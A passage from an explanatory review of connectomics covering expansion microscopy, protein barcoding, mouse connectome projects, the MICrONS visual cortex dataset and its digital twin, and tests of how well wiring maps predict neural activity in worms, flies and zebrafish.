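LICONN, a method that Tavakoli and colleagues introduced in 2024, expands tissue about 16-fold in each dimension and reaches a resolution of around 20 nanometres within each image. This was enough to trace the densely packed neurons in samples of mouse cortex. The expansion increases volume about 4,000 times, so a whole mouse brain would swell to roughly 2 litres. That is a lot of material to scan, but light microscopes are cheap. Payne expects expansion to match the resolution and speed of electron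 microscopy at a tenth of the cost.

Expansion also preserves proteins that researchers can label with coloured markers, so a map could show receptors and ion channels as well as wiring. Expansion would keep this advantage even if better software made electron microscopy cheap.

Protein barcodes are meant to help with tracing itself. E11 Bio, the non-profit where Payne works, has developed a barcoding system called PRISM. Researchers genetically modify neurons so that each produces a random combination of small protein tags throughout its body and branches. They then expand the tissue and stain for a few tags at a time to see which are present. With 18 tags, there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible combinations. If an axon disappears at a damaged spot, software can look for a piece with the same combination on the other side, so it doesn't need an unbroken path to follow.

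A mouse has far more neurons than that, so about 270 would share each combination even if all combinations were equally common. But the software only has to choose between nearby pieces. If there are 1,000 candidates around a break, the chance that any wrong one carries the same barcode as the right one is about 0.4 per cent. Real tags will do worse, since some combinations are more common than others and staining is imperfect.

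Payne hopes to reach billions of combinations and label every neuron in the mouse brain uniquely. With one billion combinations, about 7 per cent of the neurons would share a barcode with another neuron, though rarely with one close enough to cause confusion.

In December 2024 Payne, a developer of PRISM, predicted that it could cut the cost of a mouse connectome at least 100-fold and make one possible within five years. The prediction depended on increasing both the number of barcodes and the volume of tissue about tenfold every year. Nine months later, Zanichelli and colleagues still described barcoding as a proof of concept, although it had matched pieces of neurons across gaps.

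### The mouse projects in late 2026

The next goal after mapping one cubic millimetre of brain is to map about ten. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched BRAIN CONNECTS, a $150 million programme of 11 projects. *Google Research embarks on effort to map a mouse brain* (Januszewski, 2023) described the largest plan for the mouse, a five-year, $33 million project that Harvard would lead. The team intended to map 10 to 15 cubic millimetres of the hippocampal formation, a region involved in memory and navigation. That is only 2 to 3 per cent of the brain, but mapping it would produce 25 petabytes of data. The Allen Institute's *Projects launch to map brain connections in mouse and macaque* describes a separate effort to map 10 cubic millimetres.

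The Harvard project lost federal money in 2025, when the Trump administration terminated or froze more than $3.2 billion in funding for the university. The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts* reported that the cuts included two connectomics grants that had together provided more than $4 million. Harvard offered to cover up to 80 per cent of researchers' losses until June 2026, and the team looked into moving its grant to another institution.

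It is unclear whether the federal money has returned. A grant listing, *Center creating ultra-detailed mouse brain wiring maps*, shows a newer NIH application number for the Harvard centre than the one on the 2024 award. But NIH gives each year's renewal a new number, so the newer one may predate the cancellation. The Allen Institute's centre has funding planned until August 2028, according to NIH RePORTER's *Center for a pipeline of high throughput integrated volumetric electron microscopy*. Neither group appears to have published a finished map of 10 cubic millimetres.

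Researchers are still developing the tools to map a whole mouse brain. NIH's *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)* invites further proposals, with deadlines in July 2026 and February 2027. NIH plans to spend the programme's first five years on technology and the next five mapping entire brains, which would produce a mouse connectome between 2028 and 2033. Wellcome's recommendation implies a date between 2033 and 2038, and Payne's forecast is the end of 2029.

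NIH is aiming only for a map of the routes between regions of the human brain, without individual synapses. A full map would require at least a zettabyte of data, a thousand times as much as for a mouse. Forrest Collman, who leads the Allen Institute's centre, told the *New York Times* that the human brain felt "outside the range of what is possible" for now (Zimmer, 2025).

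## The cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex

In 1979 Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, advised neuroscientists not to ask for the impossible, such as "the exact wiring diagram for a cubic millimetre of brain tissue" and the firing of all its neurons. In 2016 the US government began a $100 million attempt to produce such a diagram, according to The New York Times (2025). More than 150 researchers at 22 institutions took part in the project, called Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS). Princeton University's *Scientists map the half-billion connections that allow mice to see* reports that the US intelligence office, one of the main funders, hoped to learn how the brain's algorithms work and use them in machine learning.

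A wiring map of one fly helps researchers who record from other flies, because many fly cell types consist of a few neurons that behave alike in every animal. In mouse cortex, a single cell type includes very many neurons, which respond best to different stimuli. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (MICrONS Consortium, 2025) therefore combines recordings and wiring from the same neurons in one mouse.

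### What the mouse watched

The mouse carried a gene that made its excitatory neurons produce a calcium indicator. It had 14 recording sessions within a week, with its head fixed and its feet on a treadmill. In each session it watched about 64 minutes of ten-second clips from films such as *The Matrix* and *Mad Max: Fury Road*, sports videos and journeys through a computer-generated world. Another 20 minutes of artificial patterns tested simpler properties, such as which direction of movement a neuron responded to most.

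In every session, the team showed the mouse six clips ten times each. If a neuron responded differently each time, its signal was noisy or depended on something other than the film, so the team could use the repeats to judge how far to trust each recording. They also tracked the mouse's running, eye movements and pupil size.

The consortium filmed the region where the primary visual cortex, V1, meets three higher visual areas, so that the map would include connections between areas. Software found 115,372 cell outlines in the films. Many neurons appeared in more than one session, and the consortium estimated that the outlines belonged to 75,909 different neurons. An average session yielded about 8,200 outlines, so far fewer neurons were filmed at the same time.

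### From 28,000 slices to half a billion synapses

The team then cut the tissue into 27,972 sections, each about 40 nanometres thick. People watched the cutting machine in shifts around the clock for 12 days, ready to stop it before it ruined several sections in a row. The team chose a stretch about 800 micrometres long in which no two neighbouring sections were missing. A knife change divided this stretch into two parts, with about 65 and 35 per cent of the sections, and software traced the cells in each part separately.

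The consortium puts the raw images at 2 petabytes, while The New York Times gives 1.6 petabytes for the dataset. The chosen stretch contains about three-quarters of the imaged sections, which may explain most of the difference. The stretch has a volume of close to one cubic millimetre, or about 0.2 per cent of a mouse's brain.

Software detected 524 million synapses, which the project's website rounds down to 523 million. When checked against 8,611 synapses identified by people, 96 per cent of the software's detections were real, and it found 89 per cent of the real synapses. If those rates hold throughout, the tissue contains about 565 million synapses (524 million × 0.96 / 0.89).

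Published neuron counts vary much more, mainly because they cover different parts of the tissue.

| Count | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Over 200,000 | All cells in both parts, including those that are not neurons |
| About 120,000 | Estimated neurons in both parts |
| 84,035 | Neurons that the team has separated from one another in the larger part |
| 82,247 | Cell nuclei in the larger part that software classified as neuronal |
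| 75,909 | Estimated excitatory neurons with recorded activity |
| 60,048 | Neurons classified in an early release of the larger part |

The estimate of 120,000 comes from MICrONS Explorer, the project's data website. If neurons were spread evenly through the tissue, 82,247 in 65 per cent of it would mean about 127,000 in total, which is reasonably close to that estimate. The lowest count, used in *Assemblies, synapse clustering, and network topology interact with plasticity*, comes from the first public version of the map.

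### How much of the map people have checked

Princeton University announced that Crick's exact wiring diagram was "complete", but acknowledged in the same article that proofreading was continuing. By 16 September 2024, people and programs had made 1,046,656 corrections, all in the larger part of the tissue. Only 1,433 of the 84,035 neurons (1.7 per cent) had proofread axons, and many of those axons were still missing branches.

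The automated reconstruction is much more accurate for dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its input. When the software assigned an incoming synapse to a neuron, it was right 99 per cent of the time. Many of a proofread axon's partners can therefore be identified. The consortium's example is a V1 neuron with 1,412 output synapses, of which 1,053 land on objects with a single cell nucleus. The other 359 land on fragments that nobody has attached to a cell.

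The outputs of all the proofread neurons include just over 900,000 connections, about 0.3 per cent of the 337 million synapses in the larger part. An axon needs 100 to 1,000 corrections, and a full-time proofreader can make 400 to 600 in a week. At 500 a week, correcting the remaining axons by hand would take roughly 330 to 3,300 person-years. Automatic correction should reduce this, and one program has already made more than 164,000 of the edits.

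The January 2025 version is the latest that MICrONS Explorer lists, but researchers have since published analyses of a newer one.

### Matching each recording to a cell

A neuron appears as a glowing spot in the calcium films and as a detailed shape in the electron microscope images. To use both, researchers have to match the spots to the shapes, even though the tissue shrank and warped between filming and electron microscopy.

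On the last day of imaging, the team injected a dye that made the mouse's blood vessels visible. Experts later found about 2,900 landmarks in both sets of images, mostly cell bodies and places where blood vessels branch. Software used these landmarks to calculate how to bend one volume to fit the other. After this alignment, the landmarks were off by 3.8 micrometres on average, well under the width of a cell body.

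Neighbouring neurons can still be hard to tell apart, so experts compared the pattern of cells and vessels around each one. They matched 19,181 recordings to 15,439 neurons. To check the matches, the consortium examined neurons that experts had matched independently in several sessions. Recordings assigned to the same neuron were more alike than recordings of adjacent neurons, as expected if the matches were correct.

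Software can make many more matches. It assigns all the cells at once, choosing the set of pairs with the smallest total distance, so it cannot match two recordings from one session to the same cell. One version, based on the experts' landmarks, matched 37,364 neurons and agreed with the experts 83 per cent of the time. Another, based only on blood vessels, agreed 84 per cent of the time. Keeping only the matches that both versions made left 29,620 neurons and raised agreement to 89 per cent.

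Errors matter more when researchers study connections, because both neurons must be matched correctly. If 89 per cent of matches are right and errors are independent, both matches are right in only 79 per cent of pairs. The main study of wiring and function therefore relied on matches made by people. It counted 43,679 excitatory neurons in the region where the recordings overlap with the larger part of the map, so experts have matched about 35 per cent of the possible total.

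### A digital twin of the mouse's visual cortex

The team could not show the mouse more films after slicing its brain. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) built a model to predict how the mouse's neurons would have responded. A *digital twin* of this kind is trained on one animal's recordings, but a single session provides little data for a large network. They therefore began training with more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight other mice.

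Their network has a shared core that turns video into visual features, such as movement or texture at each point on the screen. Two smaller parts adjust for the direction of the mouse's gaze and for its running and pupil size. A final part gives each neuron a position (x, y) in the visual field and 512 weights. Leaving out details, it predicts the neuron's response at time t as

r(t) = w₁φ₁(x, y, t) + w₂φ₂(x, y, t) + … + w₅₁₂φ₅₁₂(x, y, t)

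where φ₁ to φ₅₁₂ are the features from the core. To make a twin of a new mouse, the researchers leave the core unchanged and train the other parts on that animal's recordings.

Even a perfect model could not predict random variation in a neuron's responses, so the team scored the twins with

normalised correlation = actual correlation / highest possible correlation

The digital twin's score for each neuron is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses to new clips, divided by an estimate of the correlation a perfect model would achieve. That estimate is based on how consistently the neuron responds to repeated clips. For the MICrONS mouse, the twin's median score was between 0.58 and 0.76, depending on the session, while models trained on each session alone scored 0.48 to 0.65. Squaring the twin's median scores suggests that it captured about 34 to 58 per cent of the variation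 that a perfect model could predict.

In four other mice, Wang and colleagues ran a harder test of whether a model trained on natural videos could handle different kinds of image: still photographs, drifting striped patches, flashing dots, moving noise and clouds of moving dots. Models with the shared core reached a median score above 0.55 on the striped patches with 16 minutes of training video, while models without it needed more than an hour.

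They also compared the preferences of about 30,000 real neurons with those of their simulated counterparts. The median difference in preferred orientation was 4 degrees among the 11 per cent of neurons most strongly tuned to the orientation of a pattern, and 7 degrees among the top 43 per cent. The twin is therefore a good substitute for some standard experiments, at least for neurons with clear preferences.

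The 512 weights also contain some information about anatomy, though the model was never given any. A simple classifier used the weights to identify a neuron's visual area, out of four, with 68 per cent accuracy (chance was 25 per cent) and its cell type, out of 11, with 32 per cent accuracy (chance was 9 per cent). Depth could explain part of the cell-type result, because different types lie at different depths and the films get noisier further down. But a classifier given both depth and weights did better than one given depth alone.

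### Designing images for a real neuron

Researchers can test far more images on a digital twin than a living mouse could watch. They can also use feature visualisation on the twin to design an image that activates a simulated neuron. Showing that image to the mouse while recording the real neuron directly tests the image's overall effect on it, which answers part of Olah's doubt about using the technique on brains.

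Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, did this in living mice. On the first day they recorded responses to 5,100 photographs. Overnight they trained a model and used it to find the most exciting image for each neuron and 20 other images. These 20 had to differ from one another as much as possible while still producing at least 85 per cent of the maximum predicted response. The next day they showed the images to the same mice.

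Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the varied images produced on average 75 per cent of the response to the most exciting image, somewhat less than predicted. Images that differed from the most exciting one by the same amount, but in random ways, produced much weaker responses, so the model had found particular changes that the neurons tolerated.

To respond strongly, many neurons needed a fixed pattern in one part of the visual field, but almost any piece of a certain texture worked in the other. The textured part usually contained finer detail, which suggests that these neurons help detect the edges of objects. Ding, Tran and colleagues compare them to units in artificial vision networks that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other.

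Nobody can perform this final check on the MICrONS mouse. Before using its twin to design images, the researchers tested the same procedure in three living mice that had watched the MICrONS clips. The varied images produced 80 per cent of the maximum response in 399 neurons. This is good evidence for the method but only indirect evidence about any particular neuron in the MICrONS mouse. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* used twins to screen more than a million images per neuron, and acknowledges a similar limitation because its conclusions rely on predicted responses.

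### Neurons with similar responses connect more often

Earlier studies had found that excitatory neurons in V1 are more likely to connect if they respond to similar stimuli, but most covered small volumes and a single layer. Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, tested whether the rule also holds between layers and visual areas. They started with 148 neurons with manually proofread axons and 4,811 of their synaptic partners, all with recorded activity.

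They used the twin to predict each neuron's responses to 250 new clips, then calculated how strongly each pair's predicted responses were correlated. The twin's mistakes could make neurons look alike, but in other mice its estimates of similarity were more accurate than direct measurements from six repeated clips, which is all that the MICrONS recordings offer. The main results also held when they used the direct measurements.

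Similar neurons might connect only because they are close together. To account for this, Ding and colleagues compared each neuron's partners with two other groups. One was near misses, neurons whose dendrites came within 5 micrometres of its axon without forming a synapse. The other was neurons in the same region that its axon did not approach. Partners' responses were the most similar to the neuron's own, followed by those of near misses and then those of the remaining neurons. This held within V1, within the higher areas, and for connections in both directions between them.

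The near misses are a demanding comparison because most close approaches do not lead to a synapse. Within V1, axons formed only about 1.1 synapses per millimetre of dendrite that lay within 5 micrometres of them. This rate rose with the similarity between the two neurons.

The twin also separated what a neuron responds to from where in the visual field it responds. Axons tended to travel near the dendrites of neurons that were similar in either respect. Where an axon and a dendrite were already close, only similarity in what the neurons responded to made a synapse more likely.

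Neurons that responded similarly tended to have larger synapses between them, but the similarity of two neurons' responses predicts very little about the size of their synapse. The paper's text gives the correlation as r = 0.032, which would mean that similarity explains about 0.1 per cent of the variation in synapse size (r² ≈ 0.001). The reported p-value, 4 × 10⁻²¹, does not fit that correlation. With 6,608 pairs, it would require a correlation of about 0.115, which would still explain only 1.3 per cent of the variation.

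The earlier finding that connected neurons in the upper layers of V1 prefer more similar orientations than unconnected ones was not reproduced, because unconnected neurons also preferred similar orientations. Ding and colleagues think neurons in that patch of cortex share a bias towards certain orientations. A result from one animal can therefore depend on which patch is studied.

They also found that the partners of a given neuron resembled one another more than the pairwise rule predicted. To see whether such patterns might be useful, they trained an artificial network of 1,000 units to classify images, and it developed both patterns during training. Removing connections between similar units reduced its accuracy more than removing random connections of the same strength. This makes it more plausible that the patterns are useful in the brain, but nobody has removed the corresponding connections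 from a mouse.

### From simple to flexible responses

Ding, Tran and colleagues used the MICrONS map to test an idea from the 1960s about how the visual system learns to ignore irrelevant differences. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had proposed that neurons with flexible responses combine inputs from neurons with stricter ones. If so, a neuron should tend to respond to a wider range of images than the neurons that send it input.

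This pattern appears in the upper layers of V1, but the evidence is modest. On the study's scale, the range of images was on average 0.16 higher for a neuron's partners than for the neuron itself, compared with 0.14 higher for near misses. The sample contained 706 connected pairs but only 19 sending neurons. The receiving neurons were no more flexible than the near misses, so much of the difference may arise because neurons with stricter preferences formed more connections, which the study also found.

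### Inhibitory cells choose their targets

Many neuroscientists thought that inhibitory neurons in the cortex inhibit whatever excitatory neurons are nearby. *Cell-type-specific inhibitory circuitry from a connectomic census of mouse visual cortex* examined 1,352 neurons in a column spanning all the cortical layers and mapped more than 70,000 synapses from the inhibitory cells among them. The researchers grouped these inhibitory cells by which parts of other neurons they contacted and how often they targeted other inhibitory cells.

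Many inhibitory cells favoured certain types of excitatory neuron even when other types were mixed in among them. Some groups appeared to work together, one contacting the area around the cell body and another the dendrites of the same type of neuron. Nuno Maçarico da Costa, who led the study, said in The Transmitter's *Inhibitory cells work in concert to orchestrate neuronal activity in mouse brain* that even very different inhibitory cells can share a set of targets. The study also identified a new class of inhibitory cell that specialises in inhibiting basket cells, which are themselves inhibitory.

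Bodor, Schneider-Mizell and colleagues (2025), in *The synaptic architecture of layer 5 thick tufted excitatory neurons*, traced the connections of one type of excitatory neuron that sends signals out of the cortex. Close to the cell body, its axon mostly contacts inhibitory cells, which preferentially inhibit excitatory neurons of this same type. In more distant cortical areas, the axon contacts more excitatory neurons. This could make neighbouring cells compete while allowing them to cooperate with cells further away.

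An analysis by outside researchers, *Specific inhibition and disinhibition in the higher-order structure of a cortical connectome* (Reimann, Egas Santander and colleagues, 2024), also found specific targeting by inhibitory neurons. It identified large groups of excitatory neurons in which signals flow mainly in one direction.

Some of this structure may not need a special explanation. *Spatial continuity of neurons explains non-random network architecture* attributes non-random wiring to the physical layout of neurons, using a newer version of the map than the January 2025 release. An axon that reaches one cell also passes near that cell's neighbours, so some patterns will appear even if neurons do not select their partners. This challenges claims about the overall shape of the network more than it challenges the results of Ding and colleagues, who compared partners with neurons that the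 same axon had passed.

### What the dataset leaves out

All the MICrONS wiring comes from one mouse. Earlier experiments on other animals support the finding that neurons tend to connect to similar partners, but the newer findings about connections between areas need to be repeated. A second dataset, V1 Deep Dive, also combines calcium imaging with electron microscopy. *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* already uses it to estimate how often different types of neuron connect, but notes that proofreading is more advanced in MICrONS. *Eyewire II* extends the approach to about a square millimetre of mouse retina, matching activity to structure for almost 400 cells.

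The recordings are also too slow to meet Crick's description. The MICrONS Consortium calls its dataset a first draft and says that completing it would require recordings of single spikes from most of the neurons, as well as much more proofreading. Scattered light contaminates signals from deeper cells, so some apparent differences between layers may come from the microscope. Because only excitatory neurons had the indicator, the dataset maps the inhibitory cells without recording their activity.

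Long axons are cut off at the edges of the block. The longest excitatory axon traced by proofreaders by early 2025 measured 18.9 millimetres, folded and branched within a piece of tissue about a millimetre across. Many axons enter from elsewhere in the brain, and the map shows their synapses but not the cells they come from. Missing branches can also make connected neurons look unconnected. Ding and colleagues point out that this would put some true partners among their near misses, so the real tendency of similar neurons to connect may be stronger than they measured.

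Finally, the MICrONS project did not measure the strength of the synapses. A synapse's size is a rough guide to its strength, but it cannot replace an electrical recording. Znamenskiy, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Functional specificity of recurrent inhibition in visual cortex*, measured both synaptic strength and visual responses in a smaller number of V1 neurons. They found that individual inhibitory cells most strongly inhibit the excitatory neurons that strongly excite them and respond to similar images. The MICrONS data could not have shown this because they include neither synaptic strengths nor the inhibitory cells' responses.

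Simulating the tissue requires synaptic strengths from another source. *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* took them from recordings of pairs of connected neurons. In *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry*, researchers rewired a simulated piece of cortex to follow the inhibitory patterns in MICrONS. The new wiring had fewer inhibitory connections onto excitatory neurons, so the researchers had to readjust the synapses to keep their effects in line with electrical recordings. For one major class of inhibitory cell, they increased the average number of neurotransmitter packets ready for release by a factor of 2.4.

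## What wiring and recordings can predict, and why intervention is needed

The simulations of mouse cortex had to take their synaptic strengths from other experiments, and modellers have to add more than strengths to a wiring map before they can simulate the circuit. In worms, flies and fish, researchers have tested how well models predict activity when some of this information is missing.

### What a wiring map leaves out

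Knowing a cell's neurotransmitter is not always enough to tell whether its connections excite or inhibit, because some cells release more than one. Starburst amacrine cells in the retina release both GABA, which mostly inhibits, and acetylcholine, which often excites. The worm's AFD neuron has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with glutamate, but excites it through neuropeptides.

Modellers usually estimate the strength of a connection by counting its synapses, although *Connectomes*, a review of wiring maps, suggests that strength probably doesn't rise in proportion to the count. A wiring map also doesn't show how much input a neuron needs before it fires, or how quickly it responds. Some properties change while the wiring stays the same. In the network that controls a crab's stomach, for example, neuromodulators select among several possible circuits within one set of connections.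 The review therefore describes a connectome-based simulation as a twin of the wiring rather than of the living brain.

The file of an artificial network leaves nothing to estimate, because no signals act outside the connections it lists.

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of losing some of that information. They built small artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, then trained copies with the same connections that had to learn the strengths. When 10 per cent of the possible connections existed, the median correlation between a unit's responses in the original and in the copy was 0.85. When 80 per cent existed, it fell to 0.38, because there were more strengths to get wrong. Giving the copies noisy estimates of the strengths kept the correlation above 0.9 in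 both cases. Brains are sparsely connected, which should help, but real neurons are much less uniform than these units.

### Stimulating the worm's neurons one at a time

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested the oldest connectome directly. They engineered worms whose neurons carry a calcium indicator and become active under a laser. Every 30 seconds the laser excited one neuron while a microscope filmed the rest of the head. Each session lasted up to 40 minutes, enough for about 80 stimulations, so the team combined data from 113 worms. They recorded 186 of the head's 188 neurons and measured 23,433 pairs, about two-thirds of all those possible.

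Under a strict statistical test, 1,310 pairs of neurons, or 6 per cent, counted as functionally connected, meaning that stimulating one neuron reliably changed the other's activity. The true share is probably higher, because many pairs passed neither this test nor a separate test for the absence of a connection.

A signal can reach a neuron through several others, so synapse counts alone don't predict the response. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the whole network, with strengths based on synapse counts and signs based on gene expression. They scored the predicted responses with

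R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the average response for every pair scores 0. The simulation scored below 0. Still, pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. The team then fitted the signs and strengths of the existing connections to the measurements, without adding new ones. The score improved but remained poor, so bad estimates of strength were probably not the only problem.

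Some signals bypass the wiring. The researchers repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that cannot properly release neuropeptides and some other chemicals from the packets that store them. The mutants had fewer functional connections, and their responses fitted the wiring somewhat better. The study's preprint, *Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans* (2022), identifies 53 pairs of neurons that were connected in ordinary worms but passed the test for no connection in the mutants.

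A wiring map can miss strong effects of one neuron on another, as it does for the neuron RID. RID has only a few weak outgoing synapses, yet stimulating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron to which it has no direct connection. The shortest wired routes to them depended on single synapses that appeared in only one of four connectomes. The responses were weaker or absent in the mutants.

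The measured responses also predicted spontaneous activity better than the wiring did. But the experiment had limits. The worms could not move, the engineered strain was less active than normal worms, and the same stimulation could produce different responses, sometimes with the opposite sign. Randi and colleagues note in the preprint that chemicals may spread between neurons especially well in such a small animal. Wiring might therefore explain more of the fast signalling in a larger brain.

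### A fly brain with one free parameter

Predictions from wiring have been more successful in the fly, although the tests were narrower. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated about 127,400 neurons from the female fly's connectome. Each follows the same two equations:

T dv/dt = g − (v − V_rest)

τ dg/dt = −g

Here v is the neuron's voltage, g is its recent synaptic input, T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5 milliseconds. An incoming spike changes g by 0.275 millivolts per synapse, up for excitation and down for inhibition. The neuron fires when v rises from its resting value of −52 millivolts to −45. Solving the equations shows that about 160 excitatory synapses must be active at once to make a resting neuron fire.

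The 0.275 millivolts is the model's only free parameter. The other values came from earlier experiments and models.

The main test concerned feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, a motor neuron called MN9 helps extend its proboscis, the tube it eats with. Shiu and colleagues used light to activate 106 cell types in living flies and compared the results with the simulation. The model predicted that 11 types would activate MN9, and 10 of them made the proboscis extend. Four of the other 95 also did.

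That is 95 per cent accuracy, but predicting "no extension" for every type would have been 87 per cent accurate, because only 14 of the 106 types caused extension. The model's more impressive result was finding 10 of those 14 with just one false alarm. Of all 164 predictions tested, including some about grooming, 91 per cent were correct. Excluding the 106 cell types, the figure was 84 per cent.

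The model also made new predictions about a group of taste neurons labelled Ir94e. Earlier work had suggested that these neurons attract flies to low concentrations of salt. In the simulation, they suppressed feeding, but not when the sugar signal was strong. Experiments confirmed both predictions.

Many of the failures had a plausible cause. Simulated neurons are silent until something excites them, so inhibition has no effect when the simulated brain is at rest. Activating a real inhibitory neuron called Phantom makes the proboscis extend, perhaps by silencing another inhibitory neuron, but activating the simulated Phantom does nothing. The model also missed the role of Usnea, a neuron that seems to depend on neuropeptides. Shiu and colleagues don't expect the predicted firing rates to be accurate, and the model leaves out gap junctions and internal states such as hunger. Its success with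 short routes from sensory to motor neurons is therefore weak evidence that it could reproduce the rest of a fly's behaviour.

### Training a model of the fly's visual system

Lappalainen and colleagues found the missing values by training their model on a task, instead of using one value for every synapse. They modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the fly's motion-vision system. Neurons of the same type shared their properties, which left 734 free parameters. The team adjusted these until the network could estimate motion in film clips, without using recordings of neurons.

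They trained 50 such models and compared the best ten with results from 26 earlier studies. Some of the cell types respond mainly when light gets brighter and others when it gets dimmer. The median across the models gave the correct preference for all 32 types where it was known, while the single best model got 30 right. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 detect motion, but wrongly predicted how Tm4 neurons respond to brief flashes.

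With the same wiring but random parameters, the network still predicted preferences for light or dark well, but not preferences for direction. Training didn't always produce the correct direction preferences either. Among the 50 trained models, one group had T4c neurons that preferred upward motion, as they do in real flies, while in another group the T4c neurons preferred downward motion. The two groups' average errors on the task were 5.297 and 5.316, a difference of less than 0.4 per cent. In the second group, two types of input neuron had also swapped their preferences for light and dark.

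Recording from T4c would rule out the second group and correct the predictions for both input types. A few well-chosen measurements can therefore improve predictions for neurons that were not recorded.

### Does the real wiring beat a shuffled version?

Modellers often support claims about wiring by comparing the original model with versions whose connections have been shuffled. In the model by Shiu and colleagues, activating the sugar-sensing neurons always activated MN9, but it did so in only one of 100 versions with shuffled connection strengths.

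Such comparisons can be biased against the shuffled network. If a modeller adjusts the neurons' properties until the real wiring works, then uses the same properties with the shuffled wiring, the shuffled network may fail even if it could have done just as well with other properties.

Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, checked for this in three fly models. One represented the mushroom body, a centre for learning, and had to learn 60 odours in sequence. The real output wiring scored 0.09 higher than a shuffled version when both used settings chosen for the real wiring, and also when each used its own best settings. But when Liu allowed only settings consistent with independent biological data, the shuffled version scored 0.09 higher.

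This doesn't show that a fly would learn better with shuffled wiring, because the result depended on which subtypes of neuron were active. With the mix suggested by imaging, the model with the real wiring failed to learn. Real flies do learn, so the model must be missing something. Two other claims held up in every comparison Liu tried. Keeping the dopamine signals for reward and punishment separate improved learning, and the fly's internal compass needed its real layout to keep a steady heading.

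Simulated flies with virtual bodies need the same scrutiny. Liu notes that one recent model of the brain and nerve cord used the same published parameters for the real and rewired networks. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which only has to match a system's outputs, from an emulation, which also has to reproduce the internal causes of those outputs. A virtual fly that walks convincingly may be a good simulation, but its walking doesn't show that its neurons work like those of a real fly.

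### Predicting activity across a zebrafish's brain

*ZAPBench* takes the opposite approach, using recordings without a wiring map. Its models see either about four seconds or about four minutes of activity from 71,721 neurons, and have to predict the next 32 images, or about 29 seconds. The score for each image is

mean absolute error = (1/N) Σₙ |predicted activityₙ − recorded activityₙ|

where N is the number of neurons. For most of the visual conditions, 70 per cent of the data was for training, 10 per cent for choosing between models and 20 per cent for the final test. One condition appeared only in the test.

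The benchmark includes two simple predictions for comparison. One repeats each neuron's recent average, and the other uses the neuron's average response to the same part of the visual stimulus. Most models beat both overall, but not in every setting. When models were given four seconds of activity, only 53 of 120 runs beat the stimulus average at the last of the 32 images. Much of what the other runs got right could therefore have come from knowing what the fish was seeing.

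Given four minutes of activity, a model that treated every neuron separately did about as well as models that combined information across neurons. This doesn't mean that the neurons are independent, because the models may not have had enough data to learn which links matter. A simple network linking every neuron to every other would have about 71,721² weights, nine times the number of measurements in the recording, which has 7,879 time points for each neuron.

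A wiring map could rule out most of those links, and one is in preparation for the same fish. It would also help separate sensory neurons from those that process their signals. But nobody knows how low the error could go, because some of the activity is random or depends on things the microscope can't detect. Errors also tended to be larger in the pallium, a region that probably supports learning and memory.

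### The right activity from the wrong mechanism

A model can predict recordings well and still be wrong about how neurons produce the recorded activity. The digital twin of mouse visual cortex, for example, was scored on its predictions, not on whether its internal workings matched those of the cortex.

Suppose neuron 1 drives neuron 2 with strength w, and neither excites itself:

τ dz₁/dt = −z₁ + noise

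τ dz₂/dt = −z₂ + w z₁ + noise

A researcher who can record only neuron 2 might explain its activity with a connection of strength a from the neuron to itself:

τ dx/dt = −x + a x + noise

The correct value of a is zero. But when neuron 2 is very active, neuron 1 is often still active too and continues to drive it. Neuron 2 therefore quietens more slowly than it would alone, and the fit mistakes this for self-excitation. With unlimited data, a formula from Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, gives

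a = w² / (w² + 2)

If w is 4, a is about 0.89. The neuron's activity then seems to fade with a time constant of τ/(1 − a) = 9τ, nine times the true value.

The wrong model reproduces the size of neuron 2's fluctuations exactly, but it overestimates the correlation between the neuron's activity at one moment and a time τ later, predicting 0.89 when the actual value is 0.69. A careful researcher might notice this, but a brief push to neuron 2 would expose the mistake much more clearly. After 3τ, 5 per cent of the push would remain, while the model predicts 72 per cent.

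Qian and colleagues found the same problem in two larger simulated networks that kept a running total of an input. One was a line attractor, which holds the total in a pattern of activity that sustains itself. The other passed its signal along a chain of patterns, none of which sustained itself. The researchers fitted a model to 5 per cent of the neurons in each network. Both models matched the recorded activity very well, but both looked like line attractors. In each model, the slowest-decaying pattern seemed to last more than 64 times as long as the next slowest, although the chain network had no such pattern.

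This matters because several studies have used fitted models to argue that line attractors help animals keep track of rewards and internal drives. But partial recordings don't always mislead, since networks with symmetric connections did not produce false attractors in the same analysis.

### How many recordings does a known wiring map need?

In the two-neuron example, a wiring map would show that neuron 2 has no connection to itself, which rules out the false explanation. If the researcher also knows τ and the amount of noise, they can work out the size of w from the size of neuron 2's fluctuations, but not its sign, because neuron 2 fluctuates in the same way whether w is 4 or −4. Recording neuron 1 as well, or stimulating it, would reveal the sign.

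Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) developed a general theory of this problem in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*. Their preprint, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, describes training a "student" network to reproduce the activity of a "teacher" that has the same wiring but different neuron and synapse properties.

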